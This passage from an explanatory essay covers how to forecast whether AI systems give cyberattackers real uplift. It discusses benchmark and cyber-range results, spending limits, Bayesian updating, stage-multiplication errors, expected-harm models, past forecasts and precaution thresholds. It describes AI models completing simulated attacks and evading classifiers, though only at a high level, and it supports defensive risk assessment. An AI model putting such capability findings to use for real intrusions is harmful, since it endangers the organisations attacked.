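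| What would an attacker have achieved without it? | Unknown | Unknown, since the test compared models and not people |
| Who replicated it? | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | AISI repeated its own runs, but no other team is known to have done so |

Given the answers to the first two questions, the 72% evasion rate in the first study supports only a claim about feature vectors. It is nearly irrelevant to forecasting attacks on companies until somebody builds the corresponding files. The range result is much stronger evidence, and its main gap is in the third row.

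Spending limits can change a comparison between models. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the Cybench exercises with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.2% with the higher limit, which is about the same as DeepSeek's score with the lower limit but about ten points below its score with the higher one. By the paper's accounting, raising DeepSeek's limit added $18.45 to the cost of the run and produced four more solved exercises, or about $4.60 for each extra success, compared with an average of $1.03 under the lower limit. These costs cover only the models' computing, and an attacker would have other expenses.

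Low scores need the same scrutiny. In that experiment, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing 106 of them. These were the two lowest success rates in the comparison, but they mostly measure the models' filters rather than their capability.

### How far a result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new AI system provides operational uplift, meaning that attackers using it would achieve more against real targets. All the numbers in this example are invented. A result comes in, and the forecaster asks how likely it would have been if the uplift were real, and how likely if it were not. Bayes' rule combines the answers:

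P(uplift | result) = 0.2 × P(result | uplift) ÷ [0.2 × P(result | uplift) + 0.8 × P(result | no uplift)]

| Result | Chance if uplift is real | Chance if it is not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that turns up almost regardless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 22% |
| One that is rare without real uplift | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |

The first result is more likely than the second if uplift is real, but it barely changes the forecast. The size of the change depends on the chance of seeing the result if uplift is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if uplift is not real. This ratio is 1.125 in the first row and 4 in the second. Feature-only evasion studies mostly belong in the first row, because researchers can fool an undefended classifier whether or not criminals would gain anything from the method. A randomised trial on a defended network would be closer to the second row.

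An easy test, such as a benchmark near saturation, can still be informative when a model fails it. The chances of the first result not appearing were 0.1 and 0.2, so its absence would have lowered the forecast from 20% to about 11%.

The forecaster also has to consider which results would have been made public. If five teams independently run the more informative test and only successes get published, there is a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of at least one success even without uplift, because each team still has a 20% chance. If uplift is real, at least one success is almost certain. Hearing of a success should then raise the forecast only to about 27%, not 50%.

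*The opposite error is to count related tests as independent, which moves the forecast too far.* Three results with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would raise the forecast from 20% to 94% if they were independent. But benchmarks often use the same vulnerabilities, software and training data. Both ExploitBench and ExploitGym use vulnerabilities in V8, for example, so a model that remembers published material about V8 could do well on both. Suppose a model that passed the first test would pass the second 95% of the time if uplift were real and 90% of the time if it were not. The first pass would raise the forecast from 20% to 50%, but the second should raise it only to about 51%.

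News coverage can similarly make one result look like several. SecurityWeek and ThaiCERT both reported Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, but OpenAI measured it only once, so a forecaster who counted both reports would count the same runs twice.

### When stages should not be multiplied

People often estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. With five stages and a 50% chance at each, the result is about 3%. This calculation assumes one try per stage, independent stages and a single target. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

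| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One try per stage, one target | 3% |
| Up to four tries per stage | 72% |
| Half of attackers are strong (90% per stage) and half weak (10%) | 30% |
| One try per stage, but 100 separate targets | 96% for at least one break-in |

In the third row, the average chance at each stage is still 50%, but an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably one of the strong ones and will probably get through the rest. Similarly, a model that has solved the early steps of a range is more likely than an average model to solve the later ones, so multiplying average step scores underestimates the chance of a complete attack.

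The second row, like the earlier 32-step example, assumes that a failed step does not end the attack. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much a failed step sets the attacker back before calculating anything.

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's distinction between capability and risk leaves open how to estimate risk from capability. The most developed attempt comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit, whose researchers released nine models of cyber risk in late 2025. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated how these quantities would change with scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The researchers then ran many simulations with values drawn from these estimates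 to produce a range of results. They found that AI increased risk across the models, though for different reasons in different kinds of attack.

A simplified version shows how the parts combine. Take 1,000 attackers who each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is

1,000 × 10 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $25 million

If AI brings in a fifth more attackers, doubles the attempts each makes and raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, the total becomes 2.88 times as large, or $72 million. The higher success rate and the extra attackers each multiply the total by 1.2, while the extra attempts double it. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how an evaluation that measures only success rates can miss most of an increase.

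Multiplication also compounds errors. If the estimates of all three changes were twice their true values, the combined multiplier would be eight times its true value.

The largest uncertainty is in the step from score to behaviour. No experiment shows that a rise from 40% to 60% on Cybench raises criminals' success rate by any particular amount, so that step in the models relies on judgement. Simulated experts may also share blind spots from their training data, in which case consulting more of them adds little. Cybench is also now close to saturated. The models' structure seems more useful than their dollar figures, because forecasters have to write down assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden, and others can then dispute specific ones.

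A model of this kind can also tie an outcome to a benchmark that predicts it poorly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people will answer. If Herley is right, a benchmark that rewards fluent, believable messages would be a poor guide to those scammers' profits.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

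Published forecasts in this field are rarely precise enough to score. A few can at least be compared with what followed.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that its models could not yet pose severe cyber risks, but that systems that could were close. By December, its models' score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. OpenAI expected this improvement to continue and planned as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI was right that capability would keep rising. GPT-5.6 Sol reached High, and Astra reached Critical less than nine months after the December warning, so planning for High was sensible but would not have been enough for long.

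Statements about what models could not do held up less well over time. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "distinct capability ceiling". The models they tested consistently failed exercises that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and did badly at correcting their own mistakes. The ceiling may well have been real for those models, but treating it as a limit on AI in general would have been badly wrong, because by December GPT-6.2 Astra was completing an attack that typically took it more than fifteen hours.

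Test designers made similar mistakes. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, which reported that models took only months to saturate evaluations "intended to be challenging for years." David Slater, co-founder of a company that tests security with AI, said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in this claim, but the 2026 benchmark results show the same trend.

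Forecasts of harm have tended to err in the other direction. The expected wave of AI-written phishing did not appear in the 2023 figures, and mathematically optimised attacks on classifiers, which were also feared, appear in far more papers than documented crimes. On this small record, people have underestimated how fast models improve and expected the improvement to show in crime statistics too soon. A forecaster could reasonably shift capability dates earlier and leave a longer gap before visible harm. That gap may not last, though, because the older cases involved tools that still left most of the work to people. These examples are also the ones that people remembered and wrote about, and a fair record would include forecasts chosen before anyone knew the outcome.

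A forecast can be scored only if it specifies what result would settle it. "AI will transform cyberattacks by 2028" doesn't, so it can never be shown to be wrong. Forecasters could instead give a probability that, by the end of 2027, AISI will report a model that completes at least half of its runs, out of ten or more, on a range with human defenders responding. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Scores on fifty questions would be much better evidence of who is the better forecaster than scores on one.

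### Acting early or waiting for proof

The main argument for strict standards is that false alarms do harm. Export controls took Anthropic's models away from the public, including people who were using them for defence, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security controls. If the evidence behind such steps is weak, the harm may bring no benefit. Strict standards also discourage companies from overstating danger to advertise a product. Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluations to include costs and more realistic attackers, and want researchers to work more closely with industry.

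However, operational proof arrives late. Astra had been on general release for almost three months when AISI published its result, and evidence of use in real attacks takes even longer to appear. In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI accepts that safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened. The case for acting before that proof arrives is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

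The two sides are often arguing about different decisions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent damage of L if the uplift is real. It is worth taking when the probability of uplift is above C/L. A measure that costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage is worth taking above 5%, so the forecaster who started at 20% should have acted before seeing any results. A measure that costs $12 million and would prevent the same damage is worth taking only above 60%, and the forecast was still below that after the more informative result raised it to 50%. The forecaster can consistently accept the first measure and reject the second.

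This calculation leaves out the option of taking temporary measures while gathering better evidence. OpenAI's first step with Astra was roughly this. Based on a "cannot rule out" judgment, it paused the internal work that did not meet its new security requirements, and 25 days later it had enough evidence to give the model a firm rating. The approach works only if the further tests happen and the company has said beforehand which results would lift or tighten the restrictions.
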